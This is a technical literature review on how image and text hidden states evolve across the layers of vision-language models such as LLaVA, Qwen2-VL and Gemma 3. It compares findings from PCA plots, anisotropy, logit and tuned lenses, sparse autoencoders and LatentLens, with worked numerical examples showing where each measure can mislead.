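*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* compares three ways of connecting an image encoder to a language model, using the same training data and procedure for each. In LLaVA's design, image vectors are part of the input sequence. In the other two, the sequence contains only text, and every layer has its own small projection of the encoder's output, which text positions can attend to. One of these adds new attention blocks to do this, and the other supplies the image vectors as extra keys and values in the existing attention.

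The layer-by-layer analysis mainly uses Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 24-layer language model. At each layer, the study projects image and text states into three dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the three directions of greatest variation. In the LLaVA-like design, image and text states occupied separate narrow cones in the middle layers, and the cones merged by the final layers, which is almost the opposite of late re-separation.

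A three-dimensional projection can hide a gap between image and text states. If a fraction $f$ of the states are image states and the two centres are a distance $d$ apart, the gap contributes $f(1-f)\,d^2$ to the variance along the line between the centres. This is $0.25\,d^2$ with equal numbers of image and text states, but less than $0.05\,d^2$ if 95% are image states. In the 95% case, a distance of 4 contributes 0.76, and if three other directions have a variance of 1 or more, PCA discards the direction that separates the groups. The merging cones are suggestive, but measuring the distance between them would give stronger evidence.

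Other results support this merging, at least when similarity is measured by cosine. Serra and colleagues found that image and text states in LLaVA grew more aligned with depth, and *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* found the same in a frozen language model.

In the two designs with layer-by-layer injection, the image vectors stayed separate from the text states at every depth. According to the study, this is unsurprising because the language model's blocks never process these vectors as states of their own. The result is still relevant to the missing-loss explanation, because the vectors stayed separate despite receiving a training signal at every depth. Even in the last layer, text positions read the injected vectors before making their predictions, so those vectors receive a gradient, unlike the final image states in LLaVA.

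A training signal through attention can apparently make image vectors useful to text positions without placing them among the text states. In LLaVA-like models, image and text states probably come together because they pass through the same blocks. The comparison is imperfect because injected vectors also never attend to one another, but it counts against the assumption that an indirect gradient keeps image states near text in the middle layers.

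### States that scatter

The word "scattering" comes from *MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026), which presents a tool for examining hidden states and applies it to LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion. Both models use Mistral-7B, a language model with 32 layers. LLaVA-NeXT has a simple adapter that processes image vectors one at a time, while OmniFusion's adapter is a transformer that processes them together. The data were 16 randomly chosen examples from ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions, with 1,563 text states and 21,964 image states per layer.

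Their measure is anisotropy, which they define as the share of a group's variance that lies along its single most important direction. If $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k$ are the singular values of the group's states after subtracting their average, with $\sigma_1$ the largest, then

$$A = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}.$$

The four points (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have an anisotropy of 0.9, because most of their variation is horizontal. The points (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2) have an anisotropy of 0.5, the lowest possible in two dimensions. Moving either set a hundred units to the right doesn't change its anisotropy, but it makes the points lie in nearly the same direction from the origin. A group can therefore form a narrow cone in Shukor and Cord's sense and still have low anisotropy by this measure.

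The anisotropy of text states fell smoothly towards the final layers in both models. The anisotropy of image states rose and then fell in LLaVA-NeXT, while in OmniFusion it was low throughout and decreased slightly at the end. Mussabayev and Mussabayev also plotted the states in two dimensions, using PCA followed by t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. They report that text and image states scatter towards the final layers and connect this with the fall in anisotropy.

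Anisotropy is defined within one group of states, so its rise and fall among LLaVA-NeXT's image states doesn't show whether they move towards or away from the text states, even though the two patterns may look alike. The plots do show both groups, but t-SNE doesn't preserve distances between clusters, so the space between the two clouds can't be compared across layers. If the states within each group do spread out while the centres stay where they are, $R$ falls and the groups overlap more. Scattering is therefore compatible with both late re-separation and its opposite.

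LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion both started from Mistral-7B, so the rise and fall in LLaVA-NeXT cannot be an effect that Mistral-7B has on all image vectors. Mussabayev and Mussabayev attribute the difference between the models to their adapters, and suggest that OmniFusion's more elaborate adapter already does some of the processing that LLaVA-NeXT leaves to the language model. This remains a hypothesis, because the models also differ in their training and in how many vectors they use per image.

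### Does an image stay close to its own caption?

With $N$ images and their captions, where $v_i^{(l)}$ represents image $i$ and $c_j^{(l)}$ represents caption $j$ after block $l$, matched-pair similarity is

$$M^{(l)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos\!\left(v_i^{(l)}, c_i^{(l)}\right) - \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos\!\left(v_i^{(l)}, c_j^{(l)}\right).$$

In their work on the semantic hub, Wu and colleagues measured the similarity between image and caption states in LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B, using 1,000 captioned photographs from COCO, a standard image collection. In both models, images were closer to their own captions than chance would predict. They use this as evidence for a shared space, and their discussion of it does not claim that the similarity falls in the late layers. Their general method represents each input by the state at its last position. For an image in LLaVA, this is presumably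 the last patch, which can be a special case, so the result may not hold for the other 575 patches.

Even a clear late fall in $M$ would be hard to interpret, because $M$ can fall when the states lose content or when only something unrelated to the content grows. Suppose each state has three entries, one common to all images, one common to all captions, and one for the content. A photograph of a bus is (1, 0, 1) and one of soup is (1, 0, −1), and their captions are (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −1). Matched pairs have a cosine of 0.5 and mismatched pairs −0.5, so $M$ is 1. If late blocks then increase the common entries from 1 to 3, the cosines become 0.1 and −0.1, and $M$ falls to 0.2 even though the content entries have not changed.

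Wu and colleagues' experiments show that similarity can fall in the late layers even when all the inputs are text. They compared arithmetic expressions written in digits and in words, such as "5+3" and "five plus three". The similarity of matching expressions, above the baseline for non-matching ones, was high in the early and middle layers and then gradually decreased to nearly 0. The models are trained to predict the next token in both kinds of text, so a missing loss can't explain the decline. A plausible reason is that late states encode what comes next, and the two expressions are continued in different notation. If the similarity of image and caption states fell in the same way, a missing loss would not be needed to explain it.

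*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* compares images and text with matching content in Gemma 3 4B, a model with 34 layers. One experiment compares the words "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of apples, 100 of oranges and 100 images of white noise. It subtracts the average state of 100 unrelated words from the state of each word, and the average patch state of a plain grey image from that of each image. In roughly layers 1–15 and again in layers 22–34, each word was reliably closer to pictures of the fruit it names than to pictures of the other fruit. In the layers between, both words were closer to white noise than to pictures of either fruit.

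The study's main experiment gave similar results. For each of more than 100 concepts, it started from a grey image and adjusted the pixels over 600 steps until the image's representation at a chosen layer pointed in the same direction as the word's. Another model, GPT-5, then tried to name what the image showed, given a hint such as "animal". GPT-5 recognized about 40–50% of the animals when the chosen layer was 1, 5 or 10. At layers 15 and 20, the rate dropped sharply for nearly all the categories that had high rates at the earlier layers. At layers 25 and 30, it recovered to about 15–25% for animals, celebrations and cities, while most other categories stayed at zero.

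In Gemma 3, images and words match in the early layers, fail to match in the middle layers and match again in the late layers, which is the reverse of the expected pattern. The mismatch remained when a simple average of patch states replaced the weighted average. But InternVL 3 8B matched fruit to words in early, middle and late layers, and GPT-5 could still recognize the animal images made from its middle layers. The failure is probably specific to Gemma 3.

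In Gemma 3, recognition was better at layer 1 than at layer 30, so comparing only the first and last of these layers shows a decline. The decline might reflect a real loss of alignment, or late layers might be harder targets for the pixel adjustment. According to the study, a recognizable image demonstrates alignment, but an unrecognizable one doesn't disprove it. The study also subtracts separate baselines for images and words, which removes much of the modality gap before measurement. Its results therefore show whether the right image matches the right word, but not how far apart images and words are as groups.

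### A growing difference in favoured words

Shukor and Cord also report the result that most resembles late re-separation. They applied the logit lens after every layer and compared the resulting probability distributions at image and text positions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This measure is zero for identical distributions and grows when one gives substantial probability to tokens that are unlikely under the other. They report that the distributions diverged across the layers, in the same models where image and text states grew more similar.

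These two findings are compatible because the unembedding responds strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others, so a small difference between states can change the predictions more than a large one. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, and the unembedding multiplies the second entry of a state by 10 for one token and by −10 for the other. An image state (1, 0, 0) and a text state (0.6, 0, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6, but both give each token a probability of 0.5, so the divergence is zero. If the text state moves to (0.98, 0.2, 0), the cosine rises to 0.98, but the text state then gives one token a probability of 0.98, and the divergence rises to 0.60.

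Shukor and Cord also found that the distributions at text positions changed much more between layers than those at image positions, which fits output specialization. In the LLaVA variants, however, the distributions changed substantially in the middle layers, so the divergence does not occur only in the late layers. The divergence also depends on the model's scores at image positions, which standard training does not use.

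### Where the studies agree and conflict

The table sorts the findings by what each measure can say about late re-separation.

| Study | Model | Measure | Finding in late layers | Late re-separation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and Cord | Frozen Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-1.5 variants | Cosine of averages and best match | Still in separate cones, but more similar than earlier | No |
| Shukor and Cord | The same | KL divergence of vocabulary distributions | Distributions have diverged | Similar, but in predicted words only |
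| *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* | Qwen2.5-0.5B, images in the input sequence | PCA plots | Cones merge | No |
| *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* | Qwen2.5-0.5B, images injected at every layer | PCA plots | Separate, as at every other depth | No, a lasting gap |
| Mussabayev and Mussabayev | LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion | Anisotropy and t-SNE plots | Both kinds of state scatter | Not measured |
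| Wu and colleagues | LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B | Matched-pair similarity | No claim about a late change | Not measured |
| *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* | Gemma 3 4B | Matching of words and images | Match again after failing in the middle | No, but the measure removes most of the gap |
| *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* | InternVL 3 8B | The same | Match, as in earlier layers | No, with the same reservation |

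Most of the apparent conflicts come from comparing different quantities. Within a single model, image and text states can occupy separate cones, become more alike with depth, spread out within their groups and favour increasingly different words. The conflict between the lasting separation and the merging in Qwen2.5-0.5B arises because only one of the model designs passes image vectors through the language model's blocks. The disagreement between Gemma 3 and InternVL is a real difference between models measured with the same method, and it is not yet explained.

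The studies also differ in the text they use. Shukor and Cord's captions follow the image in the same sequence, so the text states can take in information from the patches over many blocks. This could make the text and image states more alike with depth even if the image states never moved towards text. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* processes the words and the images separately, which rules this out. None of the five studies compares question words with answer words.

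A sudden drop or jump that appears only at the last layer may come from the final rescaling rather than the last block. Common software applies this rescaling to the last hidden state it returns but not to the earlier ones. The rescaling multiplies each entry by its own learned factor, which can change the cosine between two states.

These studies neither establish nor rule out late re-separation in models like LLaVA. The results against it mostly use cosines or three-dimensional plots, and a large shared offset could make groups look closer by cosine similarity even as they separate. Measuring $R$ at every layer in several models, separately for question words, answer words and patches, would do much to settle whether late re-separation occurs.

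### Which states moved?

Since a growing gap does not reveal which states moved, we have to follow each group's own average from one layer to the next. Let $g$ be the average image state minus the average text state, and let $\Delta p$ and $\Delta t$ be the changes in the two averages over the next block. The squared distance between the centres then changes by

$$\left\| g + \Delta p - \Delta t \right\|^2 - \left\| g \right\|^2 = 2\,g\cdot\Delta p \;-\; 2\,g\cdot\Delta t \;+\; \left\| \Delta p - \Delta t \right\|^2 .$$

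The first term on the right comes from movement of the image states, the second from movement of the text states, and the third from both unless only one of them moves. In the example where only the text state moves, $g$ is (0.2, −0.6) and $\Delta t$ is (−0.8, 0.4). The image term is 0, the text term is 0.8 and the third term is 0.8, so the squared distance rises by 1.6, from 0.4 to 2.

The distance that image and text states each move does not show whether they get closer together or farther apart. In the fourth row of the first table, both states move a long way and the distance between them stays the same. This makes it hard to draw conclusions from existing comparisons of layer-to-layer change, which also disagree. Shanbhag and colleagues found a much larger update at text positions than at image positions in the last layer of PaliGemma, while *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual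 Context inside the VLM* found that image states change most in the later layers and text states in the early ones.

Knowing whether the image states or the text states moved would narrow down the cause but not identify it. Text states could leave the shared region because they turn into predictions of the next word, or because something in the image affects them. Running the same text with and without the image would help tell these apart, since text states should move towards the next-word prediction in both runs.

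## What late text states and late image states encode

According to output specialization, late text states should encode the next token, while late image states should still encode the patch. Decoding the hidden states can therefore help show which of them moved. There is strong evidence that late text states encode the next token. Late image states still describe their patches in many of the models that researchers have decoded. In at least one model, however, some late image states encode a next word, which the simple version of output specialization does not allow for.

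### From "Eiffel" to "Tower"

A language model that reads "the Eiffel" should predict "Tower". The vector at the position of "Eiffel" starts as the stored vector for that word, but training scores its final state by the probability it gives to "Tower". The blocks in between therefore have to turn a vector that represents "Eiffel" into one that predicts "Tower".

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Eiffel", "Tower" and "and", and each state has two entries. The unembedding uses the first entry as the score for "Eiffel" and the second as the score for "Tower", and always gives "and" a score of 0. Applying the logit lens at three depths might give these results.

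| Depth | State at "Eiffel" | Probability of "Eiffel" | Probability of "Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (3, 0) | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Middle | (1, 1) | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Final | (0, 4) | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The updates sum to (−3, 4), so the blocks both remove the current word and add the next one. The final state is at a right angle to the input.

Suppose that a patch showing the tower's ironwork also has the state (1, 1) in the middle layers. If the late blocks move only the text state at "Eiffel" and leave the patch where it is, the cosine similarity between the two falls from 1 to 0.71. If they move the patch to (0, 4) as well, the cosine stays at 1 and no gap opens. Output specialization therefore widens the gap only if the late blocks don't change image states in the same way as text states.

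A real state has thousands of entries and could keep the identity of "Eiffel" in directions that barely affect the unembedding's output. The logit lens would not show this, so we need other methods to test whether information about the current word really fades.

### How text states turn into predictions

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained networks with the same architecture, data and starting weights on different tasks. They estimated the mutual information between states and words, which measures how much knowing a state reduces uncertainty about a word. To do this, they sorted the states of the 1,000 most frequent tokens into 10,000 clusters and used the cluster labels in place of the states.

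In the network that predicted the next word, information about the current word fell with depth while information about the next word rose. Another network filled in hidden words, so its output at each position was the word that belonged there. Information about that word fell at first, then recovered in the top two layers. The content of a late state evidently depends on what the loss requires at that position.

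Of the models Voita and colleagues examined, the translation model is the closest comparison to an image patch, because its encoder states never predict a word and only supply information to a separate decoder. In the encoder, information about the current word fell much less sharply than in the next-word model, and the states changed less from layer to layer. This suggests that positions that only supply information to others keep more of their original content. But training fitted all of the encoder's weights to that role, whereas LLaVA sends its patches through blocks that learned to predict words.

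Larger language models show the same progress towards a prediction. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, tracked it with an improved logit lens. Their tuned lens first applies a learned matrix and offset to the state at each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h + b_l).$$

They trained $A_l$ and $b_l$ so that the result matched the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The decoded predictions tended to approach the final one smoothly and were better than the logit lens's throughout. A text state can therefore contain a good guess at the next word before the unembedding can decode it. Part of the apparent late switch to prediction is a change in how the state encodes a prediction it already contains. This change can still move text states away from image states.

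The plain logit lens can mislead even on text. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average distribution it produced differed from the model's own by about 4 to 5 bits, because it systematically favoured some tokens. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the token it ranked highest was often the input token. Decoding "Eiffel" at the position of "Eiffel" is weak evidence about how far the prediction has progressed, because the result varies so much between models.

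The tuned lens has the opposite weakness. It is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it can hide different predictions in earlier layers. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) chose the logit lens for this reason in *Do Llamas Work in English?*. One of their prompts for Llama-2 listed French words with Chinese translations and ended with "fleur" and an opening quotation mark, so the correct next token was the Chinese word for "flower".

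In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle, then the Chinese word's overtook it and spiked in the last five layers. This happened in models with 32, 40 and 80 layers. Wendler and colleagues decoded the state at the quotation mark, so "flower" was part of the prediction from the start. In the late layers, its form changed from a concept closer to English to a particular Chinese token.

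Models differ in how much they route their predictions through English. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) finds that Gemma-2-27b does this the most and Aya-23-35B the least, and suggests the amount of multilingual training data as one explanation.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) looked for the components responsible for late-layer computation in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They multiplied each feed-forward neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix and identified "prediction neurons", which strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and "suppression neurons", which lower them. Prediction neurons appeared around the middle of the network and were most common at about 85% of its depth, which would be layer 27 in a 32-layer model. In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumbered prediction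 neurons, and the feed-forward updates were largest.

Lad and colleagues propose four stages based on these patterns: combining tokens into words and names, building features, turning the features into predictions, and sharpening those predictions. They warn that the stages overlap and that averages over many tokens can hide what happens to particular kinds of token. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes three phases, based on the geometry of the states. Several methods detect large late updates towards the output, which matter more here than the number of stages.

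In *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, Yu and Lee (2025) used pictures of dogs to test whether the text states of vision-language models also change in this way. They asked each model whether the image showed an animal, allowing only "yes" or "no", and took the state at the last position before the answer. At every layer, they trained a linear classifier to identify the dog's breed from this state. They then changed the question and applied the same classifiers without retraining.

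When Yu and Lee asked for "1" or "0" instead of "yes" or "no", accuracy in LLaVA-1.5 rose from layer 12 to layer 15 and then declined in the deeper layers. When they changed only the wording of the question, so that the answer was still "yes", accuracy recovered in the deeper layers. The decline therefore seems to come from the form of the answer. They conclude that LLaVA-1.5 prepares the answer's format from layer 16 of 32 onwards. In Qwen2-VL-7B, they place this stage in the last eight layers, 21 to 28.

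The recovery also shows that a late text state encodes more than a prediction, because the classifiers could still identify the breed, which is irrelevant to answering "yes". If output specialization causes the modality gap to widen, the widening should begin around layer 16 in LLaVA-1.5 and around layer 21 in Qwen2-VL-7B. However, Yu and Lee decoded only the last text position, and most text positions in a conversation have a different next token to predict.

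### Decoding patches with the output vocabulary

Neo and colleagues note that the logit lens works on text because pretraining moves each state towards the unembedding's entry for the next word. They applied the lens to image positions in LLaVA-1.5, which have had no such training, and the late states still often decoded to words that describe the patch. A patch of a patterned sweater gave "diam", presumably the start of "diamond", and parts of a face gave "look" and "gaz".

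To measure this, they used 170 photographs in which an object covers roughly a sixth of the picture. For each photograph, they chose the layer at which the most object patches had the object's name as their top word. On average, this was layer 25.7 of 33 (a count that presumably includes the input), and 23.7% of the object patches had the name as their top word there. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the averages were layer 25.1 of 29 and 6.5% of object patches, based on 253 photographs.

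These percentages are hard to interpret as amounts of content because choosing the best layer for each photograph raises them and accepting only the object's name lowers them. For example, "Diam" describes the sweater well but would count as a failure.

The position of the best layer is one of the few signs that image states themselves change late in the network. The logit lens works best on states that resemble the final ones, so the best layer should tend to fall near the end. Yet on average it was six or seven layers before the end in LLaVA-1.5 and three or four in Qwen2-VL-2B. In at least some photographs, the object's name must therefore become harder to decode in the last layers, even though the method should work best there. The average doesn't show how common this change is, or whether other descriptions of the object replace its name.

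Neo and colleagues also tested whether LLaVA-1.5 uses the object patches by replacing the input vectors of these patches and their neighbours, about 33 in total, with an average vector. The model then failed on 87% of the object questions it had previously answered correctly, while replacing 40 random patches changed none of the answers. So the information about an object is mostly at the object's own position when it enters the language model.

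In another experiment, they blocked the last text position from attending to the object patches and their neighbours. Blocking this attention in layers 1–10 had no effect, but relative performance fell to 0.82 when they blocked it in layers 15–24 and to 0.89 in layers 21–31. LLaVA-1.5 therefore still uses the object's image states fairly late, so these states must also receive some gradient from the answer. However, the 21–31 window starts before the late layers, so some of its effect could come from layers 21–24.

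Krojer and colleagues trained tuned lenses on image positions for four of their models with a frozen language model, using about 1.15 million image vectors. With the tuned lens, the decoded words related to the image slightly more often than with the logit lens in one model (8.9% against 7.1%) and less often in the other three. When the language model OLMo-7B was combined with CLIP, the average across layers fell from 34.3% with the logit lens to 25.2% with the tuned lens. The early layers improved, but layers 24 to 31 lost between 31 and 44 percentage points.

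The likely reason is that the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output. At text positions, that output is a prediction of the next word, but at image positions, training applies no loss to it. If the final output describes the patch less well than earlier states do, a tuned lens that matches it successfully will hide the description in those earlier states. This fits the idea that the last states at image positions are unreliable because no loss applies there. But the lens's training may also have gone wrong in some other way, and Krojer and colleagues do not establish the cause.

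### Features learned from text alone

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, criticize the logit lens because it can only detect content in layers that already use the coordinates of the output. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

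$$h \approx b + \sum_k f_k(h)\, d_k.$$

Each direction $d_k$ is a feature, and most features have zero strength $f_k(h)$ in any given state. A state at the word "bus" might be approximately the sum of a feature for vehicles, one for public transport and one for nouns after an adjective. Researchers describe a feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly.

Venhoff and colleagues connected CLIP to a frozen Gemma-2-2b-it, which has 26 layers, and trained only a linear adapter between them. They could then use existing autoencoders, one for each layer of the text-only model, to measure how well image states fit features learned entirely from text.

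They used three measures. The first is reconstruction error, the squared difference between an image state and its approximation. The second is the share of the dictionary's features that are active, which should be low if the state consists of a few familiar features. For the third, they took the three strongest features in each image, excluding very common ones, and asked GPT-4o whether any of the features' descriptions clearly matched something in the picture. For comparison, they also applied the autoencoders to text that contained the same information as the image.

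Error and the number of active features fell in the middle-to-late layers, while the semantic match rose steeply. All three converged around layer 18. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that by that layer, image states have become combinations of the language model's own text features.

The paper's account of the curves ends with this convergence at layer 18, about two thirds of the way through the network and just before the late layers begin. The finding therefore supports the middle of the expected pattern, in which image and text states grow alike, but gives no evidence for or against a separation in the remaining eight layers.

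Part of the early misfit may come from vector length. If an autoencoder misses 10% of a vector's length, the squared error is 1 for a vector of length 10 and 100 for a vector of length 100. Image vectors are often much longer than text vectors when they enter a language model, so their error can be higher even if the autoencoder captures the same proportion of them. The semantic match does not have this problem, but it needs only one good feature among the three strongest in the whole image, so it could rise even if most patches still fitted the text features badly.

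Using a separate autoencoder for every layer removes the logit lens's bias toward the output, but an image state at layer 3 can then match only the features of text at layer 3. If early image states resemble text from a later layer, this method will show a poor fit.

### Comparing patches with words in context

Krojer and colleagues removed that restriction with LatentLens, a method that compares an image state with the states of words in real sentences, taken from several layers. They ran about 3 million short descriptions of picture regions through each language model and stored up to 20 states for every token at each of eight layers. For any image state, LatentLens finds the five stored states with the highest cosine similarity across all eight layers. A patch of a clock tower might match the state of "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

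Krojer and colleagues gave the five matching words to GPT-5, which judged whether any of them related to the image. By this standard, 68% of image states were interpretable on average across all layers and 15 models. The figure was 24% with the logit lens and 32% with EmbeddingLens, their name for comparing image states with the stored input vectors of words.

The standard is generous because one word out of five is enough, and that word can refer to something elsewhere in the picture. When Krojer and colleagues tested an adapter after only 100 training steps, LatentLens still gave about 12%, which they describe as near random. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators in 84% of 1,020 cases.

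The averages also exaggerate the difference between the methods in the late layers, because they include early layers, where the logit lens rarely works. In the OLMo models, the logit lens made 60–80% of image states interpretable at layers 24 and 30, about as many as LatentLens. But for some models built on Llama-3 and Qwen2, the logit lens did poorly even in late layers, while LatentLens did well.

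For the nine models with frozen language models, LatentLens generally found 60–85% of image states interpretable at every layer, though some OLMo variants fell to about 53% at the last layer tested. This is evidence against a strong version of the missing-loss explanation, in which late image states lose their connection to the patch. About 65–75% of the interpretations named something visible in the patch, and this share hardly changed with depth. Colour words fell from 5–6% of matches in early layers to about 3% in late ones.

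The six ready-made models varied more. Averaged over all layers, the share of interpretable states was 86% for Molmo-7B-D, 78% for Molmo-72B, 55–62% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and 33–35% for LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Fine-tuning alone does not seem to explain the low values, because the share rose by 5.5 percentage points when Krojer and colleagues trained OLMo-7B together with its adapter instead of freezing it.

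The answers required in training have a larger effect. Krojer and colleagues trained an adapter to help OLMo-7B say only whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture. The share of interpretable states fell by 34 percentage points, and the remaining matches were generic words such as "upper" and "background". An indirect loss can therefore determine what image states encode at every depth, but it does not reward preserving a patch description that the answers don't need.

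### Which layer of text does a patch resemble?

LatentLens also reports the layer of each matching text state. Krojer and colleagues found that image states at the input usually resembled text from the middle layers rather than text near the input, which they call the Mid-Layer Leap. With OLMo-7B and the image encoder SigLIP, for example, most matches for image states at the input came from layer 8.

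Their explanation is that the image encoder has already added context to the patches, whereas the language model's early blocks have to add it to words. The input vector for "bank" is the same whether the sentence is about money or a river. A patch vector already contains information about the patches around it, and it changes less than a word vector in the early layers. When the language model was frozen, the cosine between a text state and its own input often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while for image states it often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers.

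The leap may also reconcile the LatentLens results with the sparse autoencoder results. Early image states can be meaningful and still fit early text features badly, because they resemble text states from deeper layers. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies used different language models, so nobody has tested it directly.

The most important question about late re-separation is which text states the late image states resemble. If output specialization explains the separation, text states should change in the late layers while image states continue to resemble text states from the middle layers. The models differ in whether they show this pattern.

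| Model | Closest text for early image states | Closest text for late image states |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B with SigLIP, frozen | Layer 8 | The same layer as the image state |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP, frozen | Layer 16 | Layer 16 |
| Llama-3-8B variants, frozen | One fixed layer | The same fixed layer |
| Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | Layer 4 at the input, then the same layer | The same layer as the image state |
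| LLaVA-1.5-7B and four other ready-made models | Middle layers | The same layer as the image state |

Qwen2-7B with SigLIP behaves as output specialization predicts. In LLaVA-1.5 and the other ready-made models, late image states are instead closest to late text, so they seem to move along with it. The gap between them could still grow, because the best match identifies which layer's text is closest without measuring how far away it is.

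A shared offset could also produce the match between equal layers. If each late block adds a similar vector at image and text positions, an image state after layer 24 will have a higher cosine similarity with text from layer 24 than with text from layer 16, regardless of what the patch shows. The noise experiments in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* make this a serious possibility. Repeating the search with noise in place of the image vectors would show how much of the match depends on image content.

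The difference between the frozen models may have more to do with vector length than with prediction. Image states in the OLMo models reached lengths of about 1,000, while some in the Llama-3 and Qwen2 models exceeded 100,000. Late blocks can hardly change the direction of such long states, which may be why these states keep resembling the same layer of text. If so, the fixed match in Qwen2-7B is poor evidence for output specialization, even though that explanation predicts such a match.

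LatentLens has its own bias towards particular layers because its stored text representations come only from layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24 and the last two layers before the final one. A match with layer 16 could therefore reflect any layer from about 12 to 20. LatentLens also leaves out the output of the last block, the only state at image positions whose gradient is exactly zero.

A readable LatentLens label in the late layers doesn't prove that the image state encodes the labelled word. LatentLens labels a match with the word at the matching text position, whatever the text state there encodes. If a late image state resembles the late text state at "Eiffel", LatentLens labels it "Eiffel". But by then the text state mostly encodes "Tower", and that may be why the two states are similar.

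### When a patch predicts the next word

The logit lens is similarly ambiguous, because "Tower" at a patch of the Eiffel Tower could describe the patch or predict what follows "Eiffel". Pictures of written words make it possible to distinguish the two, and Krojer and colleagues tried such pictures on OLMo-7B with CLIP. For a picture containing the printed word "couch", LatentLens gave "couch", while the logit lens gave "potato", as in "couch potato".

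The frozen blocks of OLMo-7B had learned from text to turn "couch" into a prediction of "potato", and they did the same to an image patch on which "couch" was printed, although training never included a loss on predictions at that position. Krojer and colleagues present this as a weakness of the logit lens, which can return a plausible next word instead of what the patch contains. It is also relevant to late separation because it shows that late image states themselves can encode a next-word prediction.

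Image states can also undergo output specialization, because they pass through the same blocks as text. If most patches did this, text states would not move away from them, and the cosine similarity between image and text could keep rising to the last layer, as it does in several of the models researchers have measured. Late separation would then require the blocks to treat ordinary patches differently from words.

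The evidence so far consists of a few examples from one model, and patches that show a printed word are unusual. Photographs of couches would be a useful comparison. If the late states of their patches also favour "potato", the blocks turn pictured objects into predictions much as they do words. If the states favour "couch" or "sofa" right up to the output, ordinary patches don't undergo this change, as output specialization assumes.

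## How far late states move, and what happens when image states are replaced

Output specialization assumes that image states change little in the late layers while text states turn into predictions. Two studies seem to support this. In both, image states change little with depth, and replacing late image states with much earlier ones hardly affects the output. However, the network's architecture guarantees part of the replacement result, and in at least one model the image states end up pointing in almost entirely new directions.

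### Image states settle early

In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal studied LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They computed three measures at every layer, separately for image and text states, using pictures from BLINK, a collection of visual questions.

Matrix entropy measures how evenly the states spread over different directions. If $\lambda_i$ is the share of the states' total squared length that lies along the $i$-th principal direction, the entropy is

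$$S = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i,$$

and $e^S$ is the effective number of directions. Shares of 0.5 and 0.5 give exactly 2 directions, while shares of 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.06. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many coordinates we would need to describe the variation among neighbouring states. Trajectory curvature is the average angle between the update that one block adds to a state and the update that the next block adds.

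Entropy, intrinsic dimension and curvature stayed nearly constant for image states after a short adjustment in the early layers. For text states, entropy and intrinsic dimension kept rising and falling, and curvature was larger and less regular, especially in the middle layers. The pattern was similar across the model families and sizes.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that later layers mostly preserve and refine the image states. But the states could move a long way while all three measures stay constant. Suppose each state has two entries and every block turns every image state by 10 degrees. Their spread is the same after every block, so entropy and intrinsic dimension don't change, and the curvature is 10 degrees each time. After nine blocks, every image state is at a right angle to where it started. The measures are also computed separately for image and text states, so they can't show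 whether the two groups move closer together or further apart.

### Small steps can add up

The cosine similarity between a state and the same state one block later measures movement more directly. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, Liu and Wu (2026) computed it for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 examples from the model's training data. For image states it stayed above 0.92 from the first layer onwards, and Liu and Wu describe the late updates as doing almost nothing.

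A cosine of 0.92 is a turn of 23 degrees. A 32-block model has 31 steps between the outputs of its first and last blocks. If every step had a cosine of 0.92 and turned the state in an unrelated direction, the expected cosine between the first and last states would be 0.08. With a cosine of 0.98 per step, it would be 0.53. We therefore need to compare late image states directly with early ones to measure how far they have moved.

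Krojer and colleagues compared image and text states with their input vectors across layers. In their frozen language models, image states often kept most of their original direction until the middle layers. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose developers also trained the language model on images, the cosine between an image state and its input vector fell from 0.96 to 0.10. Text states started at about 0.15 and stayed low, so by the end image states had lost about as much of their original direction as text states had. Training the language model may explain this loss, although Qwen2-VL also differs from the frozen models in its data and in how it prepares image vectors.

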